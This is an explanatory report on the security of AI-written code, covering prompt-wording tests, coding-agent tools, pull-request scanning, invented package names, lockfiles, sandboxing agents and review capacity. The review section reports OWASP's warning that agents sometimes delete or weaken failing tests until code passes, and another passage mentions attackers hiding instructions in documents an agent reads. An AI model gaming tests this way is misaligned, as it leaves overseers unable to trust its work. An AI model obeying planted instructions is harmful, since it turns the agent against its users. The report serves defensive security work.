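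A prompt cannot supply everything the model needs to know. Veracode's researchers doubted that models could work out which variables need sanitizing, even if they could see much more of the program, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. SC Media reports that when Backslash Security explicitly asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for secure code, every model's output still had at least four of the ten leading CWE weaknesses.

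Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, measured how much the wording matters. Flood, a consultant at the security firm IOActive, gave nine models coding tasks with six levels of security guidance. Each answer earned two points if it was secure, one if it was partly secure and none if it was vulnerable. The scores below are percentages of the available points for four of the models:

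| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Examples of safe and unsafe code | Model reviews its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

Adding "write secure code" to the prompt helped both Claude models but lowered the scores of the other seven. Examples of safe and unsafe code worked better, improving the scores of six of the nine models.

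Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. When Flood ran models five times each at their most random setting, the gap between a model's best and worst scores averaged 6.65 points, and about 14% of individual tests went from fully secure to fully vulnerable. Scores probably varied less at the normal setting, which was less random, but a gain of two or three points is still weak evidence that any particular prompt helps.

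### What the tool around the model adds

Developers usually use a model through a tool such as Codex or Claude Code, which adds its own instructions and lets the model work on files. In the main IOActive test, Flood gave 23 models and four tool set-ups 730 ordinary coding requests that didn't mention security. The requests covered 27 programming and configuration languages, and 72 automated detectors scored the answers.

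| Set-up | Score | Vulnerable answers out of 730 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 59.5% | 247 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 78.7% | 125 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, with a security skill | 83.8% | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 55.9% | 288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 63.4% | 229 |

A security skill is a set of instructions for the agent on writing safer code. Codex's 19-point gain over the bare model is far too large to attribute to chance in a single run. The gains from Claude Code and the security skill are less certain. Cursor, the fourth tool set-up, scored 58.9% using Claude Sonnet 3.5. Flood did not test that model alone, so the score cannot show whether Cursor helped.

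Flood credits the way companies build these tools, but did not switch off their features one at a time to find out which mattered. There is also some reason to doubt the scoring, because StarCoder2, a small open model, came fourth, ahead of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on their own. As in Veracode's test, a model might score well by leaving out the difficult part of a task. The study also gives its average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places.

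### Checking the code

Teams usually check new code through pull requests, which let others inspect proposed changes before they join the shared code. OWASP wants every AI-written change to have a human owner who understands it and takes responsibility for it. A good reviewer can ask questions that a scanner may have no rule for, such as whether this user should be able to delete that account.

An agent asked to fix a login page may also change tests, settings and packages, and a reviewer who concentrates on the login page may overlook those changes. OWASP calls this the most common review failure with agents. It also warns that agents sometimes delete failing tests or weaken them until the code passes, so a team should not treat tests from the same agent as independent evidence. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, points out that beginners may lack the skill to judge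 the code at all.

Static analysis on every pull request needs less human time, and DryRun Security tested how it works with agents. The company had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family allergy tracker and a multiplayer racing game, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reported in March 2026. The prompts gave no security guidance. DryRun's own product scanned all 30 pull requests and found at least one flaw in 26 of them. It also scanned each whole codebase before and after the work:

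| Issues in the whole codebase | Before | Claude Code | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

DryRun concluded that scanning each change and scanning the whole codebase catch different kinds of flaw. The racing game suggests why. All three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but never applied it to the WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the game and server can exchange messages. The login check and the connection may each look fine in separate pull requests, and the gap shows only when a scanner examines them together. The agents also wrote code to limit repeated requests, which would stop an attacker from guessing a million passwords, but never connected it.

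Scanning each change can catch a mistake before other features depend on it. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from design choices in a single task, the one that added player logins and game saves. But a scan helps only if somebody acts on the results. Claude's first pull request for the game introduced an unprotected function that could destroy data, and the function was still there at the end.

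DryRun sells the kind of scanning it recommends, and it used its own product to decide what counted as a flaw. Its headline total of 143 issues comes from 38 scans of 30 pull requests and the codebases around them, so the total may include the same flaw more than once. The test also had no human programmers for comparison.

A second AI model can also review the code. Unlike a scanner with fixed rules, a language model can try to infer what unfamiliar code is supposed to do. According to ReversingLabs, Claude Code has a command that looks for SQL injection, cross-site scripting and faulty login checks, and an automatic version that comments on each pull request. Anthropic said the automatic version caught a flaw in an internal tool that would have let an attacker run code remotely.

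Chad Cragle, chief information security officer at the security company Deepwatch, told ReversingLabs that such tools find obvious mistakes but struggle with complex business rules and attacks that take several steps. He also worried that teams would assume AI-reviewed code was safe. Jeff Williams, co-founder of the application security company Contrast Security, found the command slow and expensive. It took over 15 minutes to check about a dozen lines, missed quite a few vulnerabilities, and cost $4.63 for three runs. Those results date from the feature's launch and are a poor guide to current models. A reviewing model may still miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, especially if they are the same model. OWASP advises against accepting AI approval in place of human review.

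### Choosing packages

OWASP's first defence against invented package names is to check that a package exists before installing it. This stops working once an attacker registers the name, so OWASP also recommends checking the package's age, download count and maintainer, and automatically blocking packages below a minimum age. It treats packages less than 30 days old as suspicious.

An attacker can pass a 30-day age check by waiting, and an unsafe package can still accumulate downloads. Bar Lanyado's test package would have passed checks on both age and downloads after three months.

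An approved list is stricter because the company's tools block any package that nobody has vetted, so an invented name fails even if an attacker has registered it. However, somebody has to examine every new request, and developers may have to wait for safe packages. An approved package can also become unsafe if an attacker later takes over its maintainer's account. Software composition analysis, which Veracode recommended, is useful for packages with known vulnerabilities but may miss a malicious package that no database lists yet.

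Lockfiles solve a narrower problem. A lockfile records the exact version of each package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. Suppose an agent installs `invented-hasher`, a name that a model made up and an attacker registered. The package manager downloads the attacker's code and adds an entry like this, simplified:

```
invented-hasher   version 1.0.0   fingerprint 9f2c...
```

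The next day a colleague installs the project from the lockfile. The package manager downloads version 1.0.0 and compares its fingerprint with the recorded one. They match because the recorded fingerprint came from the attacker's package, so the colleague installs that package too.

The lockfile would have helped if the first package chosen had been a good one. If an attacker later took over that package and released a malicious version 1.0.1, the project would not install it until someone updated the lockfile. OWASP therefore recommends pinning package versions and flagging unexpected lockfile changes for review. A reviewer can spot an unfamiliar name in those changes, but by then the package may already have run on the developer's machine.

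### Limiting what a coding agent can do

The remaining measures limit the damage when an agent installs something malicious. OWASP advises running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, and keeping the developer's passwords and keys out of it. It also recommends temporary credentials for the current task, a list of permitted commands, and no network access unless the task needs it.

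Williams, who also co-founded OWASP, would give an agent access to one project and one job at a time, according to ReversingLabs. The agent should have read-only access by default. If it needs to write code, it should submit the code as a pull request and should not be able to approve its own work or release it to users. *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026) presents similar advice from Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, including separate identities for agents and limits on their network access.

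These limits also help when an attacker hides instructions in a document or bug report that the agent reads. They protect the developer's computer and the company's systems but do little for the people who use the finished program, because an agent in a perfect sandbox can still write a login page that is open to SQL injection. Installing packages requires some network access, so a practical sandbox might allow connections only to the package registry. A malicious package could still get in, but it would have much more trouble sending stolen files out.

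### Whether review can keep up

The main objection to this checking is that people cannot read code as fast as AI tools produce it. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, ten of them contain a flaw, and reviewers catch half of those. Five flaws get through. With AI tools the team makes 350 changes, of which 35 contain a flaw, but the reviewers still have time for only 100. They catch five again, so 30 get through, six times as many as before, even though the same share of changes is flawed.

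Apiiro, an application security company, found signs of this pressure when it tracked more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories at one very large company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025). Developers who used AI tools made three to four times as many commits (saved sets of changes) but grouped them into fewer, larger pull requests, which are harder to review carefully. Security findings among Copilot users rose tenfold.

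If those figures cover the same people and period, findings per commit roughly tripled. That does not mean the code became three times worse, because commits vary in size, the findings include problems in open-source packages, and the number of Copilot users may have grown during the study. OX Security, which also sells application security, examined more than 300 repositories and found that AI-written code was no more vulnerable per line than human code, according to Help Net Security's *AI writes code like a junior dev, and security is feeling it*. OX blamed the speed of release and the loss of review.

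The usual reply is that automated review can grow with the output. Vijayan (2026), in *Can AppSec keep pace with AI coding?*, sums it up as "more AI," and InfoQ (2025) reports a call for autonomous security tools that can match the pace of AI coding. Scanning can keep up, since a company can run a hundred scans at once, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the results. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* found that static-analysis tools were fairly easy to run but that their warnings were much harder to judge, and many needed checking in context. Apiiro's tenfold rise in findings would mean ten times as much of that work unless software could also reliably dismiss the false alarms.

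Teams can save human attention by automating decisions that have clear answers, such as blocking an unapproved package. Flood recommends sending the riskiest kinds of code to security specialists and expects their time to become a bottleneck. In the IOActive test, almost 98% of the Dockerfiles, which contain instructions for packaging an application to run elsewhere, had a flaw. Flood tells companies to plan for reviews of such infrastructure code to take two to three times as long.

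Much of this advice comes from companies that would profit from it. Veracode, DryRun, Apiiro and OX sell code-security products, and IOActive sells expert security reviews. Jung (2025), a member of Apiiro's marketing staff, says in *AI-Generated Code Security* that traditional tools cannot catch the new risks in time and promotes a different approach. OWASP sells no such products, but its advice overlaps heavily with the vendors' advice, which gives theirs some support.

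The vendors' advice mostly leaves the work to the customer. CSET's *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code* argued in November 2024 that AI developers and large software producers should share the burden with individual users. Flood's comparison supports this, since moving GPT-5.4 into Codex roughly halved the number of vulnerable answers even though the user had not mentioned security.
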